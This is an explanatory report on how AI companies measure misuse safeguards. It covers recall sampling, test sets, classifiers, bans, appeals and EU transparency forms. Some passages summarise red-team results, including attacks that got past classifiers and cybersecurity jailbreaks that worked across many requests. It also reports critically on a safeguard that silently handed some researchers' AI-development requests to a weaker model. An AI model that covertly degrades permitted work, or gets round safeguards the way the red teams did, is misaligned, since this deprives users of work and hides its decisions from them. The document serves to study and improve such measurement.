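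The harm from a wrongful police referral is the hardest to undo, because the company cannot call off an investigation or make the person's employer and family forget it. The closest published figure to a count of police referrals is Meta's number of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes reports of child sexual exploitation to the police. Meta sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025 but gave no error rate. If 99% were correct, about 26,000 were wrong. A correct report can lead to the rescue of a child, so a company could reasonably accept some mistakes, but it has good reason to have a person check each case that depends on judgement.

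B also changes as AI models improve. If a new model can help a would-be attacker more than the last one could, stopping a real attempt is worth more, and the company can justify acting on weaker suspicion. With the same classifier, that means more wrong refusals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

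The passage gives no error rates and does not specify whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic could have dealt with either problem alone by moving a threshold, but that would have made the other worse. Holding back the models makes most sense if no available threshold kept both kinds of error low enough.

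## Recall: how much of the misuse is found

Recall is the share of all real violations that a system finds. A classifier can have near-perfect precision and still miss most of the misuse on a service, and only a recall figure would reveal it. In symbols:

recall = T ÷ (T + M)

T is the number of violations the system flagged, and M is the number it missed. A company can multiply the number of flagged items by the precision to get T. M is much harder to obtain because staff have to label a random sample of the unflagged traffic and scale up the number of violations they find. The proactive rate is easier to calculate only because it leaves out M.

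### Looking for missed violations

In an earlier example, a million messages contained 100 violations, and a classifier flagged 595 messages, 95 of them correctly. Its recall is 95%, but the company knows only that reviewers confirmed 95 violations. To estimate how many violations the classifier missed, the company has staff label 10,000 of the 999,405 unflagged messages. Each violation in that sample stands for about 100 among all unflagged messages.

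| Violations found in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 49% |
| 2 | 200 | 32% |
| 3 | 300 | 24% |

The classifier actually missed five violations, so about 95% of samples of this size will contain none of them, and the company will then estimate a recall of 100%. Most of the other samples will contain one, giving an estimate of 49%, and no sample of this size can produce the correct figure.

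Even if a sample of 10,000 messages contains no violations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 missed violations and a recall of 24%. Labeling a million messages spread over 100 such days would find about five missed violations, enough to give a 95% interval for recall of roughly 89% to 98%.

These calculations assume perfect labels. A reviewer who mistakes one harmless message in 10,000 for a violation adds an average of one false violation to each sample, enough to make a recall of 95% look like 49%. But apparent violations are so few that specialists can recheck every one. Violations that reviewers fail to recognise are harder to correct, because they are left out of M and make recall look too high.

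### Sorting the unflagged items before sampling

A cheaper method comes from Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, who interpret the EU's requirement to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation as a call for precision and recall. Their method, stratified sampling, works like the earlier example with high- and low-scoring views, but divides the unflagged items into more groups:

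1. A classifier trained for the purpose scores every unflagged item for how likely it is to be a violation.
2. The company sorts the items by score into bins of equal size. Wei and colleagues mostly used eight.
3. Staff label a small random pilot sample from each bin, for example 50 items.
4. The company uses the pilot to divide up the remaining labels. Each bin's share is proportional to its size multiplied by √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the bin's violation rate. A bin of almost entirely harmless items needs few labels, and a mixed one needs many. The calculation adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that every bin gets some labels.
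5. The company multiplies each bin's violation rate by the bin's share of all unflagged items and adds up the results. This gives the violation rate among unflagged items.
6. Multiplying that rate by the number of unflagged items gives M.

As with Pinterest's weighted sampling, a poor classifier does not bias the estimate.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, each already labelled for toxicity by at least ten people. About 100,000 of the comments were toxic. As a stand-in for a real moderation system, the researchers used a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It removed about 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic, so it found only about a third of all the toxic comments. It still classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, because most were harmless and it did not remove them. A filter that removed nothing would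 have classified about 94% correctly.

The researchers then hid the labels and counted how many they would have to reveal to estimate the filter's recall. Of the comments the filter had left up, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value took 2,247 labels with simple random sampling and about 940 with the stratified method. Both methods gave a range for recall of 29% to 38%. Estimating the rate to within a twentieth of its value took about 36,000 and 15,000 labels, respectively.

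The conditions of this test were favourable. A keyword filter misses many comments that a language model easily recognises as toxic, so the scores in step 1 separated the bins well. An AI company's best classifier has usually already given the unflagged traffic low scores, so sorting that traffic by similar scores would save far fewer labels. The count of 940 also leaves out about 11,000 labelled comments that the researchers used to train the scoring model.

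Misuse of AI services can also be much rarer than toxic comments. Wei and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 0.1%, a simple random sample needs about 96,000 labels for the same relative accuracy. Their formula gives about 9.6 million labels for a rate of 0.001%. Stratification would hardly reduce that number if no pilot sample contained any misuse, because Step 4 would then treat all the bins alike.

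### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues also estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments from each forum.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Share of comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
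| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

These estimates are upper limits because the researchers had incomplete records of the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This matters little for r/politics, where about nine in ten attacks stayed up even on that generous assumption. In r/legaladvice, moderators also removed many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removals there were for personal attacks, recall was about a third.

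The published margins of error look far too small. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives a 95% interval for recall of 81.4% to 86.0%, but an attack rate of 1.5% among 400 comments means the labeller found only six attacks. By the usual formula, the attack rate could be from 0.3% to 2.7%, and recall from about 74% to 96%. The paper calculates that estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take 5,027 labels in this forum, yet its interval from 400 labels is narrower than that.

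Label error adds to the uncertainty. When a second person labelled 100 comments, the two labellers disagreed on 4%, which is more than the percentage of r/legaladvice comments that were attacks. The study shows convincingly that the forums at the top and bottom of the table differ, but it can't rank the ones in between.

### Live traffic, test sets and red teams

Recall is the share of misuse that is found, but companies and researchers measure it on at least three different things: the real misuse on a service, the examples in a test set, and the attempts by a red team (people who deliberately try to get past the safeguards). Only the first measures how much of the actual misuse a company finds.

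Wei and colleagues point out that a platform already measuring prevalence has most of what it needs to calculate live recall, because prevalence after enforcement is an estimate of what the system missed. Outsiders cannot calculate Meta's recall because Meta reports prevalence as a share of views but enforcement as a count of items. An AI company could avoid this mismatch by counting messages for both.

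OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, contains part of such a calculation. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. The report doesn't estimate how many of those answers other safeguards would catch, so the figure measures prevalence for the model alone. OpenAI also warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

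The recall figures in the same report come from a test set and cover the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on the model's answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test set combines borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in real use. Specialists checked the examples. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set or the proportion of each type. With 100 biology examples, the margin of error on 94.8% would be about 4.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about 1.4. The table also gives no precision or false positive rate, which matter because a classifier that flagged every message would have a recall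 of 100%.

The proportions of each kind of violation in a test set affect measured recall because some are easier to catch than others. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of plainly worded requests and half of disguised ones. If 80% of real attempts are plainly worded, its live recall is about 89%, but its recall on a test set with equal numbers of both would be 74.5%. OpenAI's examples are deliberately difficult, which could make its figures lower than live recall. But a company can only test for kinds of misuse it has noticed or imagined, and leaving out the rest makes recall look higher.

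Results from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for an earlier biology classifier. That test included attacks that a previous version of the classifier had missed, so the increase from 83.8% to 94.8% is not evidence that the classifier improved.

An outside test of the GPT-5.6 generation gave a much lower figure than OpenAI's 94.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wrote its own requests and decided which of them a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of those, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, tested together with its safeguards, refused 82.9%. OpenAI's figure could still be right, because SecureBio may want refusals where OpenAI's policy allows an answer, and some of the answers it counted carried less risk than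 others. SecureBio also found that Astra refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Red-team results depend on the skill and persistence of the attackers. In a test of GPT-5, participants on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality reports of successful attacks on the model. OpenAI sorted these into six types of attack and reviewed ten examples of each. Its classifier would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two were not real violations. This is encouraging, especially because the model had already failed to refuse in these cases. But examples of the same type share a weakness, so the 60 examples are closer to six independent tests of the classifier.

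Safeguards that block most attempts can also still let a persistent attacker through. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports an early recall of 93.5% on important prompts from red-teamers working on new biological threats. If each attempt had a separate 6.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may ban the account first. Still, in every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found cybersecurity attacks on GPT-5.6 that worked across many different requests, often within hours. The institute could see more of the safeguards than an ordinary attacker can. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

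### When the model would have refused anyway

Classifiers protect models that already refuse many harmful requests. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that these classifiers are weakest on the harmful requests the model would answer. Recall over all harmful requests can therefore overstate how much protection a classifier adds.

Suppose people send 100 harmful requests, and the model on its own would refuse 90 and answer ten.

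| Requests | Total | Flagged by the classifier | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 90 | 85 | 94% |
| Answered by the model | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The classifier's recall is 90%, but it reduces the number of harmful answers only from ten to five. If it had caught 90% of the harmful requests that were answered, one harmful answer would have remained.

The difference could be larger for a model that already refuses almost all harmful requests. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time without the classifiers. If the classifiers caught 94.8% of the remaining 5.7%, about 0.3% of the requests would lead to an unsafe answer. If they caught only half, about 2.9% would, nearly ten times as many. The 94.3% and 94.8% figures come from different tests, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for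 the live service.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, which is sensible, but the recall table hints that separate checks can still overlap. If the overall figure counts violations caught in either the prompt or the answer, and all three figures rest on the same examples, independent checks would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity violations. The actual figure was 80.6%, barely more than for checking the answers alone.

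Flagging a request that the model refuses is still useful, because it can help the company identify someone who keeps trying, and the model may answer a reworded version. Recall over all harmful requests is the right measure of how well a company detects attempts. A company would have to report recall separately for the requests that the model answers to show how much harmful help its classifier prevents.

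### Why child-safety reports do not measure recall

Like Meta, AI companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that its service had eight times as much abuse or that it found a larger share of it.

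If each report covers one incident, the number of reports is

reports = incidents × recall ÷ precision

Without false positives, a company that finds 10% of its 100,000 incidents sends 10,000 reports, the same number as a company that finds all of its 10,000 incidents. Recall can't be calculated without the number of missed incidents, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes.

The size of the service probably explains part of the gap. More users and more uploaded images mean more reports, even if abuse is equally common and detection equally good. Features also matter, since a service that generates images can produce illegal material as well as receive it.

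The companies may also differ in which traffic they search and how they search it. Hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 (84%) of Anthropic's reports. A classifier for new material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming. The page does not account for the remaining 254. Anthropic describes this detection as covering uploads to its own services, so the total may leave out material sent through other companies' apps. OpenAI gives no breakdown by method.

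Hash matching can only find known images, so they would make up most reports if the classifier missed most new ones. The high share of hash matches therefore doesn't show that most abuse material on Claude was already known. Adding fingerprints to the hash list or lowering the classifier's threshold would raise the number of reports even if users uploaded the same images.

As with Facebook's removal counts, the total depends on what a company counts as one item. OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content, or about one per report. Anthropic does not publish the number of images its reports cover, and a single report might cover many.

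## Appeals, overturned decisions and official reporting forms

A user who loses an account by mistake usually notices before the company does. Appeals can therefore uncover wrongful bans that the company's own checks missed, and some companies publish how many appeals they receive and how many succeed. Readers can calculate three rates from these totals:

- The appeal rate is the share of enforcement actions that users appeal. A sudden rise may be the first sign that a new classifier is flagging the wrong people.
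- The appeal overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the company reverses. It measures how often a second look changes the result once someone has objected.
- Overturns per action are the reversals as a share of all enforcement actions, appealed or not. If every reversal was justified, at least this share of the actions was wrong.

If a company bans 1,000 accounts, receives 40 appeals and restores ten accounts on appeal, then 4% of bans were appealed, 25% of appeals succeeded and 1% of bans were overturned. The third rate is always the product of the first two. None of the three is an error rate, although a company might be tempted to present the 1% as one, and its critics might be tempted to do the same with the 25%.

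### Anthropic's bans from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has published the necessary totals for every half-year since the second half of 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
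| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold, so the overturn rate tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. But reviewers may also have become more lenient, or many of the new bans may have been easy for users to disprove.

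The totals give only a very wide range for the share of bans that were wrong. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes, namely the 42,000 that Anthropic reversed. The upper limit is about 97%, because any of the 11 million bans that nobody appealed could also have been wrong. If 5% of those were, Anthropic left about 550,000 mistakes uncorrected, 13 times as many as it overturned.

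Timing adds a smaller uncertainty, because Anthropic publishes the numbers of appeals and overturned bans but not how many appeals it had decided by the end of the period. Anthropic warns on a help page that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 14% instead of 10.6%.

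### Who appeals

People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Wrongly banned users have a better chance of winning, so they have more reason to appeal. But someone who opened a free account last week may switch to another chatbot, while a scammer whose income depends on an account may appeal every ban. The next table shows the effect of varying only how likely wrongly banned users were to appeal, assuming that reviewers decided all 398,000 appeals correctly.

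| Wrongly banned users' chance of appealing, compared with correctly banned users' | Share of all bans that were wrong | Number of wrong bans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 1.2% | 130,000 |
| 5 times as high | 2.3% | 260,000 |
| The same | 10.6% | 1.2 million |
| Half as high | 19% | 2.2 million |

Every row is consistent with Anthropic's published totals. The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where wrongly and correctly banned users are equally likely to appeal. There is no particular reason to expect the two groups to appeal at the same rate.

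The appeal procedure also affects who appeals. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) tested this on Reddit by asking some banned users for more information before moderators would consider their appeals. Out of 880 appeals in total, moderators granted 42 from this group and 48 from a group that used the normal procedure, a difference that chance could explain. Users whose appeals looked more likely to succeed were more likely to complete the extra steps.

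Extra steps in an appeal process can change the overturn rate without changing how many people get their accounts back. In the group that faced extra steps, the overturn rate would be 9.5% if the forum counted all 442 appeals, but about 29% if a third of the users completed the steps and the forum counted only their appeals. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, which may also deter some people.

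### Bans for other reasons

Many of Anthropic's bans may have nothing to do with misuse. The company's help page lists three reasons for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. Someone banned because of their location may have used Claude only for harmless tasks.

Anthropic's description of the totals has also changed. In August 2025, it mentioned only violations of the company's usage policy. By January 2026, it also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. Either way, readers cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were for misuse.

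The mixture can hide large differences. Suppose 10 million of the bans were for location or automated sign-ups, and none of those users appealed. Then 28% of the other 1.4 million bans would have been appealed and 3% overturned, compared with 3.5% and 0.37% of all bans.

Location bans can also be wrong in ways that misuse bans cannot. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), and Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If such a user appealed and won, the reversal would raise Anthropic's overturn rate but would not show how well the company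 detects misuse.

### Who decides

An overturned ban means that the company reversed its decision, not necessarily that the decision was wrong. Reviewers may restore an account because the user apologised or the violation was minor. They may also repeat the first reviewer's mistake and uphold a wrongful ban. If Anthropic's reviewers restored 5% of correctly banned accounts, those could make up to about 20,000 of the 42,000 overturned bans.

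Judging companies by their overturn rates gives them an incentive to reject appeals. Rejecting nearly every appeal makes a company look accurate, while reviewing appeals generously raises its overturn rate and may make it look careless. A low overturn rate is reassuring only if someone outside the company has checked a sample of the rejected appeals.

In the EU, users of online platforms can take some disputes to independent bodies such as the Appeals Centre. The Appeals Centre often cannot review account bans because, according to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed in the vast majority of suspension cases. A chatbot ban would be at least as hard to review, because the evidence is usually a private conversation.

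Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by rechecking a random sample of bans, as Meta does with removed posts. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. Separate samples of that size for misuse, location and terms-of-service bans would together equal 1.5% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in early 2026. The samples would include people who never appealed, so the result would not depend on how easy the appeal form was to find.

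Random rechecks cannot replace appeals, however, because appeals can bring in evidence the company did not have. A banned toxicologist can explain why she asked about poisons, and a banned traveller can prove where he lives. A reviewer who sees only the company's records might confirm both bans. Rechecks still give a better estimate than appeals of how often a company misapplied its rules to the evidence it had.

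### Decisions that users cannot see or contest

Bans are a small part of enforcement on an AI service. A service that handled a billion queries a day and refused 0.05% of them would make 500,000 refusals a day. In 23 days, it would make as many refusals as Anthropic made bans in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's appeal form is for bans, and users who want to contest a warning have to send an email. Neither route is meant for contesting a refusal to answer a question, such as one about chemistry.

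Few people would appeal a refusal, because a reversal two weeks later would be useless to them. The appeal overturn rate therefore covers the decisions that hurt individual users most but leaves out refusals, which are by far the largest group.

A user may not know about a decision. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had a safeguard for requests about advanced AI development. For example, if a researcher was using it to build an AI model, a less capable model could answer instead, without notice. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and AI researchers protested after it was discovered.

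Anthropic changed course within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see when an older model, Opus 4.8, took over a flagged request, and developers connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to create competing AI systems. It said the restriction did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

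While the safeguard was hidden, a false positive would have looked to the user like an unusually poor answer. Researchers could not have complained about a particular decision, and outsiders could not have counted the false positives. Secrecy does prevent attackers from using a visible notice to test which wordings set off a classifier. But it also removes one of the few outside checks on false positives, which is a serious drawback when the safeguard affects legitimate researchers.

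Even users who are notified of a decision have no formal way to get it reversed. Anthropic could add a button for disputing fallbacks and refusals, besides checking a sample of them itself. The share of users who pressed it would not be an error rate, for the same reason that the appeal rate isn't, but a sudden rise would show Anthropic where to look for errors.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

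The published totals discussed so far are voluntary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online services to report on how they moderate content. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes the EU's system as the most developed and likely to be copied elsewhere.

The Act requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and the number of complaints and reversed decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set standard forms for this information, consisting of a spreadsheet of figures and a set of written answers. Companies had to start collecting data for the forms on 1 July 2025, and the Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* gives early 2026 as the due date for the first reports.

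| Subject | What companies must report |
|---|---|
| Complaints | The number received, and how many decisions the company upheld, partly reversed, fully reversed or never reached |
| Automated moderation | Accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier, with a description of the method |
| Exposure | A measure such as the share of views that went to illegal or forbidden content |
| Enforcement actions | The number of each type, by the kind of rule broken |

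The forms would fill several gaps in Anthropic's voluntary figures. They separate decided complaints from those that ended without a decision, and complaints about account closures from complaints about removed content. They also have a category for violations of geographical requirements, so a company can report location bans separately from misuse. But the complaints section has no column for the rule the user was accused of breaking, so readers can learn how many bans were for location but not how often users got them overturned.

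The reporting requirements for automated moderation are unclear in places. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, was nearly 95% even for the keyword filter that missed about two-thirds of toxic news comments. Precision and recall are more informative, but the forms ask for them "for automatically removed content", and a company cannot calculate recall from removed content alone. The rules let companies choose their sampling method and do not require a margin of error, so two companies could report the same recall from very different tests.

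Social-media companies have had trouble with the forms too. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first standardised reports from the eight largest platforms in the EU, covering the second half of 2025. They compared the reports with 630 million records of individual decisions that the platforms had sent to a public EU database.

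All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave different information in the two places. X took a median of 31 days to send its records. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, which would make any rate per Dutch user far too low. Common forms have not been enough to make the figures comparable, even for the services they were designed for.

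### How OpenAI and Anthropic filled in the forms

The forms suit AI services less well. They list ways to restrict a post, such as removing it, ranking it lower or limiting it to adults. A refused answer fits none of these, because no user posted it and nobody else would have seen it. The company could file it under "other" or decide that the form doesn't cover it. The exposure measure has a similar problem, since it refers to views.

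Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. In it, Anthropic writes that the reporting format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to fall under the Act and limited its data to those. The report includes bans, Anthropic's own detection systems and the blocking of illegal web addresses by the company that supplies Claude's search results. Its figures can't be combined with the worldwide ban totals, which cover different months and a wider range of activity.

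OpenAI applied the forms to more of its services. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The data covers EU users for all of 2025.

Two of OpenAI's choices make its totals easy to misread. If it took several actions over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, it counted each action separately. It also counted warnings as suspensions of the service, although a warned user can keep using ChatGPT.

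Suppose OpenAI removed one item from each of 1,000 accounts, closed all 1,000 accounts and warned 3,000 other users. On the form, each removal and closure would count as a separate action and each warning would appear as a suspension. The total would be 5,000 actions, including 3,000 suspensions, even though OpenAI had suspended nobody. If it later reversed 50 of the closures, that would be 5% of closures but only 1% of all actions. OpenAI disclosed both choices, so a careful reader can allow for them, but someone who downloaded only the spreadsheet could easily conclude that it had suspended thousands of people.

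OpenAI also sorted user reports by the violation the user alleged, but took action according to the violation its reviewers found. If someone reported a fraudulent post as hate speech, the report would count as hate speech even if OpenAI removed the post for fraud. Dividing the number of actions in a category by the number of reports in it would therefore give a meaningless success rate.

Neither company gives an accuracy figure or error rate in the document that accompanies its data. OpenAI's letter says only that people supplement its automated systems and that safeguards are meant to reduce mistakes. Both companies refer readers to the spreadsheets for the required figures. This is a poor way to present them, because a precision of 90% means little without an explanation of who checked the decisions and how they chose the sample.

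In its report for 2024, filed before the standard forms applied, OpenAI answered the question about errors without giving an error rate. Under the heading "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", it reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The test score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A 42% increase could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28, which would still be poor, or from 0.6 to 0.85. Neither increase would show how many of OpenAI's actual decisions were wrong.

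According to the same report, an automated system counted each account's violations and sent warnings, but staff usually reviewed the violations that could lead to a closure. A person also reviewed each appeal. These checks probably prevent some wrongful bans, but without a sampled error rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many still occur.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, which will apply to it from January 2027.

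OpenAI will have to report every six months instead of once a year. It must also assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, pay for a yearly independent audit and give regulators data on request. The audit could make the biggest difference to the figures discussed here if the auditors test how OpenAI calculated its error rates and relabel a sample of its decisions, rather than only checking that it completed every field.

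It is still uncertain how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) concludes that the duties will apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but the Commission has not designated the chat function separately, and many chats involve no web search.

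OpenAI must assess risks from its service and any "related system", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* also notes that the Commission may investigate related systems. Coverage of the chat function is the part of the designation that matters most for measuring misuse, because someone can ask for a phishing email without searching the web.

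The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data. Qualifying researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes private chats and the reasons for bans. Researchers who pass formal vetting can request internal data to study risks to society or to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. For example, they could ask for the results of any rechecks OpenAI does on a random sample of bans and refusals.

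## Long conversations and agent tasks

The message "Can you make it sound more urgent?" is harmless if the user is drafting a reminder about a school trip, but part of a fraud if the draft is an email that pretends to come from a bank. A labeller who sees only that message cannot tell which it is.

Prevalence, precision and recall all depend on labels for individual items. A reviewer can usually judge a social-media post from the post itself, because its readers see little more than that. But a forbidden task on an AI service can extend over many messages, or over hundreds of steps by an agent. The measured rate therefore depends on how much the reviewer sees and what the company counts as one item.

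### What a labeller needs to see

Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten of those conversations, the user spends ten messages getting help with a phishing email, and only one of those messages looks like misuse on its own. Labellers who see each message in isolation will find ten violations among 20,000 messages, a rate of 0.05%. If they can read the whole conversation, they will mark all 100 messages, a rate of 0.5%. The share of conversations that contain misuse is 1%.

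Missing context can also make the rate too high. The request "Rewrite the threat, but angrier" looks like abuse on its own but is harmless in a conversation about a crime novel.

| Level | What the labeller needs to see | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The request, the answer and any attached file | An openly forbidden request |
| Conversation | All earlier messages and answers, and any instructions from the app's developer | A forbidden task split into harmless-looking parts |
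| Account | Summaries of other conversations, their dates and any earlier warnings | Harmless-looking requests that are suspicious in large numbers |

Some misuse is visible only at the level of the account. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example in describing how Anthropic monitors agents that operate a computer. A single request for Claude to click a button on a website doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

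A labeller who reads a 20-message conversation to judge one message sees about 20 times as much of someone's private chat as one who reads only that message. The extra context can also make the judgement harder. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether people and AI models could recognise wrongdoing from a series of steps that each look legitimate. In one case, a university publishes its admissions criteria, changes their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Together, the steps suggest that someone is preparing to favour particular candidates.

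After the researchers removed human labellers with very low scores, the rest scored 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, but they agreed with each other only moderately. Three models built to detect harmful content scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Flagging every case would have scored 0.67, because half of the cases were unethical. A general-purpose model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.84, so some AI models can do the task, but a classifier trained on openly harmful text may be nearly useless for it.

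The cases in *PreAct-Bench* stop before the first openly unethical step, so they contain only what a real-time classifier would have seen by then. A labeller measuring prevalence can read to the end and will often find the purpose stated there. A company that uses these labels to calculate its classifier's recall should expect some misses that nobody could have caught at the time.

### How far account-level review helps

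Social platforms already deal with much of this by reviewing accounts as well as single posts. Roblox, a gaming platform whose users send about 6 billion chat messages a day, does so to find adults who groom children. Its safety chief, quoted by Newsday, said that its older filters judged only one or a few lines of text, whereas grooming appears over a very long period.

Roblox (2025) describes Sentinel, a system that compares each message with two collections of past messages, one harmless and one from confirmed violations. "Where are you from?" resembles the second collection, but Sentinel sends a case to a human reviewer only when such messages form a continued pattern. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety software, describes this as adding up weak signals over a rolling window of a user's recent messages.

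Sentinel measures whether a few high scores skew the distribution of a user's scores, because an average would hide a few worrying messages among hundreds of friendly ones. It also corrects for volume, so that users don't look dangerous just because they send many messages. Trained analysts then review the flagged cases.

AI companies can do something similar. Sumers and colleagues describe a method in which a model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, typically for one user at a time. Staff read the result and check it against the original text before Anthropic acts on the account. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries to be accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful. The method also flagged some harmful uses that its instructions had not described.

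Account-level review therefore works well for deciding whom to investigate, but it is less useful for measurement. Roblox credits Sentinel with 35% of the cases it detected in the first half of 2025 and with helping to produce about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Like the proactive rate, the 35% leaves out the cases the company missed. To estimate prevalence by account, a company would have to review a random sample of accounts, including unflagged ones.

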